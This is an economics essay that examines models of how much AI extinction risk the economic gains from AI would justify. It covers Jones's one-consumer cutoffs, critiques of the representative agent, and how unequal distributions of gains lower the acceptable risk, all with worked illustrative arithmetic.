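# One average consumer or many unequal ones: valuing AI's economic gains against a shared risk of extinction

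## How one-consumer models set an acceptable extinction risk

Economists who model advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have recently had to weigh the prospect that machines take over much of the work of invention and production, raising living standards many times over, against the risk that the same technology kills everyone. They ask how probable extinction can be before the economic gains no longer justify the risk. Their answer is usually a single percentage, which depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people grow richer, how much a year of life is worth, and whose consumption the modeller counts.

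The best-known attempt to set an acceptable extinction risk is Charles Jones's *The AI Dilemma* (2024). The 2023 working paper version gives the full calculations. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10% a year if nothing goes wrong, but brings a small one-time chance of killing everyone. Should people develop it? Jones calls this choice "The Oppenheimer Question" in his later slides, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

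The gamble's growth rate and extinction risk are assumptions rather than forecasts. American income per person has grown at about 2% a year for 150 years, so 10% would be extraordinary, and Jones says he picked it to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In his more recent essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he considers faster growth distinctly possible but expects "weak links", the tasks that machines still cannot do, to delay it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports the two routes to extinction that worry Jones: a person uses AI to make something like an engineered virus, or a superintelligent system wipes people out itself. Estimates of the probability vary widely. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of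 the question.

In these models, an imaginary social planner chooses the policy with the highest total expected welfare. To simplify the calculation, the models use one imaginary consumer, the representative agent, who receives average consumption and stands for the whole population.

### Utility, death and the value of a year of life

A utility function converts a person's yearly consumption, c, into a number for how good that year is. Almost every economist assumes that an extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the function flattens as consumption rises. The parameter γ (gamma), or curvature, measures how fast it flattens. At γ = 1, or logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so going from $40,000 to $80,000 is worth as much as going from $80,000 to $160,000. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one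 before, and at γ = 3, a quarter as much.

Jones uses the form that is standard in macroeconomics:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

A utility scale has no natural zero, and Jones sets the utility of death to zero. Being alive must then have positive utility, or nobody would prefer living. But for γ above 1, the term with c in it is negative (at γ = 2 it is −1/c), so without a large enough constant ū the model would imply that an ordinary American is better off dead. The size of ū therefore determines how much better life is than death, and the modeller needs evidence from outside the model to set it.

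That evidence comes from what people pay for safety. If each of 10,000 people would give up $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death. That $10 million is their value of a statistical life, or VSL. It scales up what people would pay to avoid small risks and does not price the life of any identified person. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, derives the link to utility in his *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. When a person's chance of death rises slightly, the money needed to keep their expected utility constant is u(c)/u′(c) per unit of added risk, where u′(c) is the extra utility from one more dollar.

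Dividing again by consumption gives the quantity that drives everything else:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) · c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption. For the United States, Jones starts from a VSL of about $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, so a year is worth about $250,000. Consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. If consumption is measured in units of today's average, c = 1 now, and setting v(1) = 6 gives ū = 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3.

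All these versions give the same value for a year of life today, but different values once people are richer. With log utility, the value is v(c) = 6 + log c, which rises slowly with consumption. At γ = 2 it is 7c − 1, which rises linearly, so a person whose consumption has doubled values a year of life at 13 years of that doubled consumption. Richer people have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another pay rise, and higher curvature strengthens both effects.

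### How long to let the AI run

In Jones's simple model the planner chooses only T, the number of years to run the AI. Each year multiplies consumption by e^g, where g is the growth rate, and carries a probability δ (delta) of extinction. After T years consumption is c₀e^(gT) and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To strip out timing, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. With N people and a discount rate ρ, which shrinks the weight on later years, expected welfare is

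e^(−δT) · (N/ρ) · u(c₀e^(gT)).

Now consider running the AI for one more year. The gain is g percent more consumption for each of N people. The cost is a probability δ that each of N people loses everything, which in units of consumption comes to δ times v(c). Both sides carry the same factor N/ρ, so it cancels, and the planner should continue for as long as δ · v(c) is below g. The stopping point is

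v(c) = g/δ.

With growth of 10% a year and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10. A year of life is currently worth 6 years' consumption, so the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough for a year of life to be worth 10 years' consumption.

With log utility, log c has to rise by 4 for the value of life to reach 10, so consumption has to grow about 55-fold. For comparison, American GDP per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 10% growth a year this takes 40 years, and a 1% annual risk over that time adds up to a 33% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, the value of life reaches 10 after consumption rises by only 57%, so the planner runs the AI for four and a half years and accepts a 4% chance of extinction. At γ = 3, the planner runs it for 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%.

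Then Jones doubles the annual risk to 2%. The ratio g/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches the AI on, whatever the curvature of utility. He describes both risk figures as "completely made up", so the useful result is how abruptly the best policy changes between them. Under log utility, raising the risk from 1% to 2% a year, a difference well within anyone's uncertainty, changes the best policy from 40 years of AI to none.

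The stopping rule is nearly as sensitive to the starting v of 6. In his 2025 paper on safety spending, Jones keeps the $10 million but uses the 2023 figure for consumption per person, about $56,000. With the same 40 remaining years, v is then about 4.5. As an illustration, putting 4.5 into the simple model with the 2% annual risk leaves v below the threshold of 5, so the planner runs the AI for about five years under log utility and a little under one year at γ = 2. Switching between two reasonable measures of average consumption is therefore enough to overturn the result that the planner should stop at once.

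The set-up is also biased because the economy doesn't grow while the AI is off. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a summary for non-economists of Jones's paper of the same title, adds 2% growth without AI and spreads the risk over time. For a planner with near-log utility, these changes cut the optimal time to run the AI from 37 years to 15, though Houlden finds that they matter much less in most of his other cases.

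### The one-time cutoff

Jones's second model removes the need to guess an annual risk. The planner faces a single choice, to adopt AI for good or never. Adoption brings faster growth for ever and one immediate draw, in which every human dies with probability δ. Write U(no AI) for total welfare along the ordinary path and U(AI) for total welfare if AI arrives and nobody dies. Adoption is worthwhile when (1 − δ) · U(AI) is greater than U(no AI), so the largest acceptable risk is

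δ* = 1 − U(no AI) / U(AI).

This is the risk cutoff, the share of the good future that the planner would give up by staying on the ordinary path.

The calculation is short enough to do by hand at γ = 2, and the small economy it describes is a useful one to keep in mind. Today's consumption is 1 and ū is 7. The planner discounts each future year by 2%, of which 1% is pure discounting (net of births) and 1% is the ordinary chance of dying. Without AI, consumption grows at 2%. Welfare per person is then the discounted value of living for ever at the maximum, 7/0.02, less a term for the years when consumption is still short of that maximum, 1/(0.02 + g). As illustrative arithmetic on Jones's calibration:

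- Without AI: 350 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- With 10% growth: 350 − 1/0.12 = 341.7.
- Cutoff: 1 − 325/341.7 = 4.9%.

Growth that is five times faster forever is worth about 17 years of today's average consumption to the average person, while what that person risks to get it is worth 325 years. The acceptable risk is small because nearly all the value lies in being alive at something like the current standard of living.

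Jones repeats the calculation for other curvatures and for a singularity, which in his model means consumption becomes infinite the moment AI arrives. The last column of the table gives the highest utility a year can reach, calculated from his calibration. A year today has a utility of 6 in every row.

| Curvature γ | Cutoff with 10% growth | Cutoff with a singularity | Ceiling on a year's utility |
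|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93.4% | 106 |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 7 |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 6.5 |

The 35% in the top row and the 33% from the simple model are different quantities, although Jones reads the first as confirming the second. The 33% is the total risk a planner accumulates by stopping at the best moment. The 35% is the risk at which the planner is indifferent to whether AI goes ahead, so any smaller risk leaves a net gain.

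With γ = 2, a planner who put the risk of extinction at 1% would go ahead with AI. At 5%, the lower median in the survey of AI researchers, the planner would be almost exactly indifferent, and at 10% would refuse, even if AI would bring a singularity. The paper's cutoffs for γ = 2 are based on consumption gains alone. If AI also halves the death rate, they rise to between 25% and 30%.

### Why infinite consumption buys so little

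In the model, even unlimited wealth justifies only a 7.1% risk of extinction, because the utility of a year has a ceiling. For any γ above 1, the term with c in it shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, so utility can approach ū but never pass it. At γ = 2 the ceiling is 7 and an average American is already at 6, so AI can raise the utility of a year by at most 1, however much it produces.

AI would account for only part of that seventh. Ordinary growth of 2% would also carry people towards the ceiling, more slowly, and with a 2% discount rate it captures exactly half the distance in present value. That leaves one fourteenth, or 7.1%, for AI to add, so growth faster than 10% has little left to contribute. Jones told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, that 10% growth "would be just as good as a singularity",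 though in his own calibration with γ = 2 it delivers two thirds of the welfare gain that a singularity would.

Weighing the future more heavily lowers the acceptable risk further. When Jones cuts the pure discount rate from 1% to −0.45% without changing death rates, the singularity cutoff at γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. In the limit of no discounting, the cutoff goes to zero. A longer future puts more people at stake and gives ordinary growth more time to reach the ceiling without AI.

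When γ is 1 or less, utility has no ceiling, so infinite consumption brings infinite utility and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer γ above 1, in line with a large literature in economics. That is a fair reason, but it means choosing the utility function partly by what it implies for the case being studied.

The height of the ceiling is also uncertain. Jones infers it from how Americans now trade money for safety, at today's incomes and with today's goods. Houlden reports the economist Philip Trammell's objection that a person with unlimited money a thousand years ago could not have bought antibiotics, and someone with unlimited money today cannot buy whatever people will invent next. If new products raise the maximum, ū should rise over time, and the room above an average American life is larger than one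 part in seven. Nobody has a good way to measure how much larger, because VSL studies record only choices among things that already exist.

### Where the single consumer enters

These calculations do not depend on who receives the money. For a real population, the planner would add up each person's utility at that person's own consumption, u(c₁) + u(c₂) + …. Jones replaces this sum with N · u(c), where c is average consumption. He makes this explicit in his 2025 paper, whose model begins with "a representative agent deciding how much to consume today". When consumption rises 55-fold in the simple model, it rises 55-fold for every person, and the 341.7 in the worked economy is each person's welfare with AI as well as the average.

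The risk is also the same for everyone. Extinction kills everyone, so each person's chance of being killed equals the chance that humanity ends. A planner who adds up identical people facing identical odds must therefore choose the same risk cutoff that any one of them would choose alone. Jones points out that his planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because each gives an individual a 10% chance of dying. Many readers will resist this conclusion. Lashkari questions the same step in his slides, asking whether human extinction equals the death of all individuals.

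The average person is a safer stand-in for everyone when modelling extinction than when modelling growth. Extinction by definition kills everyone, whatever they earn, but the idea that growth raises everyone's consumption by the same proportion is an assumption about wages, ownership and taxes, none of which the model includes. Jones does remark that poor people would accept larger gambles than rich ones, because extra consumption means more to them, but his equations contain only one kind of person. Population size cancels out of v(c) = g/δ because the N people who would die are also the N people who each receive the full rise in consumption.

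## The case for modelling one average consumer

W. M. Gorman showed in 1953 that a single consumer can exactly reproduce a whole population's demand only if rich and poor households spend an extra dollar in the same way. If they do, moving a dollar from one household to another leaves total spending on each good unchanged, so total demand depends only on total income. The utility function in Jones's model meets this condition for ordinary consumption, provided everyone has the same γ and the same patience. A rich household then saves and spends in the same proportions as a poor one.

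The condition fails for safety. On Jones's calibration with γ = 2, someone who consumes c times today's average values a year of life at 7c² − c times that average, so what people would pay for safety rises roughly with the square of their income. Suppose, for illustration, that half the population consumes 1.5 times the average and the other half 0.5 times. Each richer person would value a year of life at 14.25 and each poorer person at 1.25, for a mean of 7.75, while the average consumer would value it at 6. With log utility (γ = 1), the mean is 6.13, so the error is small, and it grows with γ.

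### Insurance and redistribution

A more general result holds when insurance markets are complete, meaning that people can insure against every event. Takashi Negishi showed in 1960 that a competitive economy reaches the same outcome as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of everyone's utility, with heavier weights on richer people. George Constantinides used this in 1982 to show that, with complete markets, one suitably constructed consumer reproduces the prices and totals of an economy of many different people. In such an economy, a programmer could have bought a policy years ago that pays out if AI takes over programming. People with the same γ would share all economic risks, and each would keep a fixed share of total consumption whatever happened. Someone who consumed half the average before AI would consume half the average after it, so the markets would produce the equal proportional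 gains that Jones assumes. The possibility of extinction doesn't undermine this argument, because no policy could pay out after it.

This approach also solves the problem with safety, because the constructed consumer's value for a year of life equals the average of what real people would pay for one. If Jones's $10 million is an average over rich and poor, his calibration already accounts for inequality, and his 4.9% cutoff at γ = 2 is exactly right for Negishi's planner. The drawback is that each person counts in proportion to their consumption raised to the power γ, so at γ = 2 someone who consumes three times as much as a neighbour counts nine times as much in the decision.

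A planner who can move money freely doesn't need such weights. This planner counts everyone equally and moves money from richer people to poorer ones until everyone consumes the average, so total welfare is exactly N · u(c). The same formula therefore fits both a society that leaves inequality alone and weights people by their spending, and a society that has abolished inequality. That probably helps explain why economists with quite different politics are comfortable with it.

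### Kirman's objection

The economist Alan Kirman criticised the practice of modelling a group as one consumer in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992). He argued that even if every person makes consistent choices, their combined choices may not look like those of one consistent person. When they do, the single consumer may still react to a new policy differently from the group. It may even prefer a policy that every member of the group would reject.

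The small worked economy easily produces that last possibility. Suppose all the extra growth from AI goes to the richer half of the population, while the poorer half stays on its ordinary path of 2% a year. In illustrative arithmetic at γ = 2, the poorer half gains nothing and should refuse any risk. The richer half would accept a risk of up to 3.4%, since its members are already close to the ceiling on utility. The average consumer would accept up to 4.9%, and so would take a 4% risk that every real person would refuse.

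Defenders can answer part of this. If the modeller sets the average consumer's value of a year of life to the true mean of 7.75, the cutoff falls to 3.9% and the average consumer refuses too. More generally, defenders usually reply to Kirman that economists should judge the average-consumer model by the size of its errors, which are often small. In *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (1998), Per Krusell and Anthony Smith built a model economy whose members could not fully insure against losing their jobs. Average wealth alone predicted the economy's path almost perfectly, because the people who held most of the wealth saved at much the same rate.

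That is a good answer about saving and interest rates, but it doesn't settle the AI question, which requires judging welfare rather than forecasting totals. Even after the repair, the poorer half in the example refuses every risk, while the average consumer accepts any risk below 3.9%.

### Why modellers keep the average consumer

Much of the practical case is that governments can handle the risk and the distribution of gains separately. They can use AI regulation to decide whether to accept the risk of extinction for the economic gains, and taxes to decide who receives those gains. Refusing AI to protect workers' incomes would forgo the gains for everybody, when a transfer could protect the same incomes for less.

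The transfer also takes a smaller share of consumption over time. In the worked economy, consumption after ten years is 2.7 times today's level with AI and 1.2 times without it. Giving everyone what they would have consumed without AI would take 45% of total consumption after ten years, 20% after 20 and 9% after 30. These figures are illustrative and assume that the taxes do not slow growth. Because utility is bounded, concentration among the very rich also hardly matters if everyone else gets a decent share. At γ = 2, a person consuming ten times today's average has a utility of 6.9 a year, and one consuming a thousand times the average has 6.999. A government could therefore compensate people, but the average consumer is a fair summary only if it does.

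Modellers can also argue that other uncertainties matter more than inequality. Curvature (γ) alone moves Jones's cutoff by more than a factor of ten. A correction for inequality that halved the cutoff at γ = 2 would matter less than the choice between γ = 1 and γ = 2, so it seems sensible to settle curvature first. But γ also measures how much more a dollar is worth to a poor person than to a rich one. Anyone unsure about γ is therefore also unsure how much inequality matters, and the two have to be settled together.

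Simplicity is a better argument for modelling one average consumer. Jones's stopping rule contains a growth rate, a risk and a value of life, and a reader can change any of them and see how the answer changes. A heterogeneous-agent model, one in which people differ, also requires forecasts of wages, share ownership, taxes and transfers for decades after AI arrives. Each forecast is a guess, and it is often hard to tell which one produced the answer.

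### Spending on safety

The case for modelling one average consumer is probably strongest in Jones's 2025 paper on safety spending, because the gains from AI hardly enter it. Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much a society should spend to lower a one-time risk of extinction. The average consumer gives up some consumption every year for a decade to lower the chance of dying at the end of the decade. The baseline risk is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The consumer's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption, excluding anything AI might add.

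On these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That is about four times the share of GDP that the United States lost in limiting Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Most of the inputs are guesses, so Jones also draws them at random 10 million times, with a risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a removable share anywhere from none to all. The best spending level averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the draws and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. When Jones raises the maximum risk to 10%, the average rises to 20.7% of GDP.

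Spending at least 1% is right in 65% of the draws. Jones chose the ranges the draws come from, so 65% is not the probability that the conclusion is true.

Because everyone faces the same risk here, it matters little who wins and who loses from AI, but it still matters who pays. As an illustration, suppose each half of the population chose a flat levy for everybody, using this paper's numbers and its curvature of 2. The poorer half would choose between 5% and 6% of income, and the richer half about 21%. The average consumer would choose 15.8%, so modelling only that consumer hides a nearly fourfold difference between the two halves.

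### Wealth as a source of safety

In Jones's models, growth and safety conflict. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that over the long run they often do not. The planner in their model chooses at each moment how much potential consumption to give up for safety, for example by banning risky production methods or paying for pandemic detection. Technology grows steadily, and without such sacrifices it makes the world more dangerous every year.

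At first the planner sacrifices nothing, because people are too poor to give up consumption and the future is not yet valuable enough to protect. As people grow richer, the value of life rises, as it does in Jones's model, and the planner gives up a growing share of consumption. The yearly risk of catastrophe rises and then falls, a pattern called a Kuznets curve. If γ is above 1, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have some chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually, even under the best policy.

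In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's (2025) example, with γ at 1.5 and growth of 2% a year, the risk today is 0.1% a year and rises for about another 25 years before it declines. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because humanity spends less time in the dangerous period. The parameters are partly illustrative, so the direction of the effect matters more than its size. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

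The planner's welfare depends only on total consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that it can be read as the expected utility of a representative household, or as the sum that a planner would maximise for a growing population. The result might still hold when gains are concentrated, but only if the planner can tax the owners. An extra dollar is worth very little to them, so paying for safety out of their consumption barely reduces welfare. Otherwise, people whose incomes have barely risen must make the sacrifice, and they have little reason to want more safety than before.

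### A very low tolerance for risk, and its source

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, return to Jones's original question of how much risk to accept. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity. They compare a world where humans stay in control and the economy grows at 1.75% a year with one where AI takes over the main decisions and growth rises to between 5% and 40%. If the AI's goals conflict with human survival, everyone dies immediately. In other scenarios, the AI starts with good goals but cannot correct them later, and extinction comes after a delay.

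The paper's preferred case assumes a curvature of 1.5, a discount rate of 3% and growth of 30% a year. The planner then accepts an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. (One passage misprints this as 0.0028%.) If extinction is certain but delayed, the planner goes ahead only if it is at least 196 years away. Raising growth from 10% to 40% a year increases the acceptable immediate risk only from 0.18% to 0.30%, compared with 20% to 53% under log utility.

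These tolerances are far below Jones's, mostly for reasons other than curvature. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of death equal to the utility of consuming one unit a year, which they describe as a subsistence threshold. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 of those units. If that is American consumption of $56,000 a year, the threshold is little more than a dollar a year. Life at today's standard is then far better than death, which makes the implied value of a year of life very high. The last column below keeps their growth and discount rates but sets the value of a year of life at Jones's 6 years of consumption.

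| Curvature | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Acceptable immediate risk, Growiec and Prettner | Acceptable risk if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log) | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | about 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | about 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

The second and last columns are illustrative arithmetic. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same utility formula, also with a curvature of 1.5, but put today's consumption at about nine times the level at which life is no better than death. A year of life is then worth 4 years of consumption, in line with estimates based on what people pay for safety. The claim that a realistic planner would reject AI unless it were almost completely safe therefore depends on a value of life about a hundred times larger than the evidence supports. A cutoff of 16% or 7.8% is still below many published estimates of the risk.

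Growiec and Prettner's case for spending on safety holds up better. With log utility, they find that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With a year of life worth 6, the figure is still about 80%.

This is also an argument for simple models. Three or four inputs produce the whole table, so a reader with a calculator can work out which one is responsible for a result. In a model with hundreds of kinds of household, the same choice of zero could go unnoticed.

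Growiec and Prettner write down a general measure of welfare with adjustable inequality aversion, which ranges from counting only total consumption to counting only the consumption of the worst-off person. They leave inequality aversion out of their calculations, arguing that it would only add another way for an AI's goals to depart from people's. They also warn that large parts of the population may do badly even under an AI that cares about human welfare in general. But in their calculations, a dollar is worth much less to humanity in 2050 than today, because humanity will be richer, yet it is worth the same to a billionaire and a cleaner. It is hard to see why being richer should make a dollar worth less across years but not across people.

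### What private ownership of AI breaks

If a small group owns the AI companies and governments redistribute little, Gorman's result still holds, because total demand for ordinary goods depends on total income. But it doesn't help us decide whether a larger total income justifies a risk of death for people who receive none of the increase.

The insurance argument fails because people cannot buy the protection it assumes. To keep their share of consumption, people whose wages AI may replace would need to have bought AI shares or insurance against displacement before the risk arrived. But insurers do not cover the disappearance of an occupation, workers cannot sell a stake in their future wages, and most savers cannot buy into a company whose founders and early investors keep the shares. People's consumption then depends on what they own, so it no longer grows in equal proportion, and Negishi's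 fixed weights are no longer guaranteed to reproduce the market outcome.

Assuming that transfers are limited rules out a planner who can redistribute freely. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, warns that without competition policy and changes to political institutions, AI would bring more inequality than anyone has experienced and might not make growth take off.

How much this undermines the average-consumer model depends on how limited the transfers are and when they come. In the worked economy, a tax of 10% of total consumption, shared equally, would give everyone about a quarter of today's average after ten years of 10% growth. After 30 years it would give everyone twice today's average, even if they had no other income. At γ = 2, that would take an average American halfway to the ceiling on utility.

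## The case that concentrated gains lower the acceptable risk

If no such tax arrives, most people could bear the full risk of extinction and get almost nothing in return. Accounting for this only requires changing who receives the extra consumption in Jones's model. His utility function, value of a year of life and planner can stay the same.

Some research supports this worry. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, argue that generative AI narrows the gap between strong and weak workers on a given task but can still widen overall inequality, because it shifts value towards assets that few people own. In their model the outcome depends partly on whether AI stays proprietary or becomes a commodity. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a much worse case, which he treats as a tail risk. A few AI companies absorb a large part of the economy,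 and their owners, who no longer need other people's labour, lose any reason to support a basic income. Carvalho thinks total output might even shrink. The argument against using an average consumer is more optimistic about AI, because it starts from the full predicted rise in average consumption.

### Why an uneven gain is worth less

Rearranging Jones's condition for adopting AI gives the cutoff as odds:

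δ* / (1 − δ*) = [U(AI) − U(no AI)] / U(no AI).

(A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.) The way people share the extra consumption affects only the top of the fraction, which is the total gain in welfare. The bottom is the welfare people would have had without AI, all of which they lose if everyone dies.

An uneven split of the same total consumption always lowers average utility. Suppose two people would each consume 10 after AI arrives. At γ = 2, where u(c) = 7 − 1/c, each has a utility of 6.9 a year. If 8 units move from one to the other, they consume 2 and 18. The first person loses 0.40 and the second gains 0.04, so the average falls to 6.72. This is an example of Jensen's inequality: if a function flattens as it rises, its average over several values is never more than its value at their average.

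Jensen's inequality only compares an uneven outcome with a perfectly even one. To compare two uneven outcomes, economists use a result from Anthony Atkinson's 1970 paper on measuring inequality. In a tribute, Aaberge et al. (2017) credit that paper with radically changing how economists think about the subject, but note that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969.

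Atkinson's result uses the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of all consumption that goes to the poorest 10%, the poorest 20% and so on. Taking a dollar from a poorer person and giving it to a richer one pushes the curve down. Schwartz and Winship, in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality*, explain that ranking two populations of the same size and average income by their Lorenz curves amounts to accepting a single principle, that a transfer from a richer person to a poorer one reduces inequality. So if one curve lies below another, a series of transfers from poorer to richer people leads from the higher curve to the lower one. Each transfer lowers total utility because the poorer person values the dollar more. For a given average gain, a lower Lorenz curve therefore means a lower δ* under any utility function that flattens as consumption rises.

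### A two-group economy

How much lower the acceptable risk is depends on the numbers used, and all the figures below are illustrative arithmetic on Jones's calibration. Suppose everyone starts at a consumption of 1, AI arrives all at once, and average consumption rises tenfold and stays there. Without AI, consumption stays at 1. As before, a year of life today is worth 6 years of consumption, so a year's utility is 7 − 1/c at γ = 2 and 6 + ln c with log utility. Because nothing changes after the jump, we only need to compare one year.

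If everyone's consumption rises from 1 to 10, utility at γ = 2 rises from 6 to 6.9. The highest acceptable odds of extinction are then 0.9/6, or 0.15, which is a probability of 13.0%. With log utility, the gain is ln 10, about 2.3, and the highest acceptable probability is 27.7%.

If a tenth of the population takes the whole gain, each of them must reach 91 for the average still to be 10, while everyone else stays at 1. At γ = 2, each winner gains 0.989 in utility, or 0.099 averaged over the whole population, and the cutoff drops to 1.6%. With log utility, each winner gains 4.5 and the cutoff is 7.0%.

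The equally distributed equivalent, from Atkinson's paper, summarizes losses like these. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, defines it as the income which, if everyone received it, would produce the same social welfare as the actual distribution. At γ = 2 it is 1 divided by the average of 1/c, or 1.11 here. With log utility it is the exponential of the average of ln c, or 1.57. Average consumption has risen by 900%, but the planner values the outcome the same as an 11% rise for everybody at γ = 2, or a 57% rise with log utility. The one-consumer formula still gives the right cutoff at γ = 2, provided the single consumer receives 1.11 instead of 10.

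The table extends the example in both directions. The average is 10 in every row.

| Consumption after AI | Equally distributed equivalent, γ = 2 | Equally distributed equivalent, log | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 10 | 10 | 10 | 13.0% | 27.7% |
| A tenth at 82, the rest at 2 | 2.22 | 2.90 | 8.4% | 15.1% |
| A tenth at 91, the rest at 1 | 1.11 | 1.57 | 1.6% | 7.0% |
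| A tenth at 93.25, the rest at 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.21 | none | 3.1% |
| A tenth at 95.5, the rest at 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.85 | none | none |

"None" means that the planner refuses AI even if it carries no risk of extinction. At γ = 2, this happens when the other nine-tenths lose a quarter of their consumption to displacement, even though the economy is ten times larger. With log utility, the planner would still accept a 3.1% risk at that loss, but would refuse any risk if the nine-tenths lost half.

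In the second row, nine-tenths of the people receive just 10% of the total gain, perhaps through cheaper goods or slightly higher wages. That doubles their consumption, and the cutoff at γ = 2 recovers from 1.6% to 8.4%. So the low cutoffs come less from the winners' wealth than from everyone else standing still, and a fairly small trickle undoes most of the damage. (Whether taxes could supply that trickle is a separate matter.)

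### Outpaced or left out

When everyone gains, inequality alone lowers the cutoff only modestly at γ = 2. Suppose consumption rises to 5 for nine-tenths of people and to 55 for the richest tenth. The average is again 10, but the cutoff is 12.0%, against 13.0% under equal shares, because someone at 5 already has most of the utility that higher consumption can add.

In another possible future, a tenth of people stay at 1 and everyone else rises to 11. Its Lorenz curve crosses that of the economy with the rich elite, so Atkinson's result can't be used to say which is more unequal. The poorest tenth do better in the economy with the rich elite, while people in the middle do better in the one with the excluded minority. With log utility, the cutoffs are 23.6% with the rich elite and 26.5% with the excluded minority. At γ = 2 both happen to be 12.0%, and at γ = 3 the order flips, to 7.4% and 6.9%.

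Crossing curves are common. Schwartz and Winship found that 50 of 66 pairs crossed in income data from twelve countries around 1950. AI could plausibly produce the same pattern if, for example, it raised pay for manual work and returns to capital while cutting the incomes of lawyers and programmers. The claim that concentration lowers the acceptable risk is therefore a theorem only when the curves don't cross. When they do cross, whether the claim holds depends on the value chosen for γ.

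### Is this aversion to inequality too strong?

Here γ describes both how a person values getting richer and how gains to different people are ranked, which are separate ideas. *Inequality and Coordination* (2026) uses a measure of tolerance for inequality that is mathematically identical to the standard measure of tolerance for risk, but its individuals face no risk, so the two concepts differ.

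Creedy sets out Atkinson's thought experiment for judging how strong a given aversion to inequality is. A judge carries money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket and decides how much can leak before the transfer is no longer worthwhile. If the richer person has twice as much and inequality aversion is 1, the judge tolerates losing half. The gap in the two-group economy is far bigger. At γ = 2, the judge would take $1,000 from someone at 91 as long as 12 cents reached someone at 1. With log utility, about $11 would have to arrive. Someone can be very cautious about dying and still find it absurd to take $1,000 from one person to give another 12 cents.

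The planner can separate the two judgements by keeping γ = 2 for weighing consumption against extinction and using a lower inequality aversion for comparing people. With an inequality aversion of 0.5, which means that about $105 of the $1,000 must reach the recipient, the equally distributed equivalent is 3.4 and the cutoff is 10.6%. With an inequality aversion of 1, the cutoff is 5.7%. Much of the fall from 13.0% to 1.6% therefore comes from assuming that the planner dislikes inequality as much as people dislike risk.

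Defenders of the single γ can reply that a person who doesn't yet know which group they will join faces the inequality as a risk, with a nine in ten chance of staying at 1, so the curvature of that person's own utility is the right number to use. This seems convincing for a young worker with no savings and no idea which occupations will survive, but less so for people who already know whether they own a large stake in an AI company. A planner might also want to give extra weight to the worse off, which would lower the cutoff further, but the figures here don't include any such weight.

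### A whole distribution of gains

Real gains would not fall into two neat groups. A more realistic assumption is that consumption after AI is lognormal, so that the logarithms of people's consumption follow a bell curve with variance σ². For a lognormal variable, the average of c raised to a power k is exp(kμ + k²σ²/2), where μ is the mean of ln c. Setting k = 1 gives average consumption, exp(μ + σ²/2). The equally distributed equivalent is the average of c^(1−γ), raised to the power 1/(1−γ), which works out as exp(μ + (1−γ)σ²/2). Dividing the second by the first leaves a compact rule:

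equally distributed equivalent = average consumption × exp(−γσ²/2).

In the example of a tenfold rise, everyone starts at 1. If σ is 1 after AI, the equivalent is 3.7 at γ = 2, with a cutoff of 10.8%, and 6.1 with log utility, with a cutoff of 23.1%. That spread gives a Gini coefficient of 0.52, on an index that runs from 0 when everyone is equal to almost 1 when one person has everything. If σ is 1.5, the Gini is 0.71, well above even South Africa's (about 0.63). The cutoff is then still 16.4% with log utility but falls to 0.8% at γ = 2. At a Gini of 0.72, the planner with γ = 2 would reject AI even with no risk of extinction.

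The collapse happens because, when a lognormal distribution widens around a fixed average, its lower tail falls. In an economy ten times richer, fewer than 4% of people end up poorer than they began at σ = 1, but more than a fifth do at σ = 1.5.

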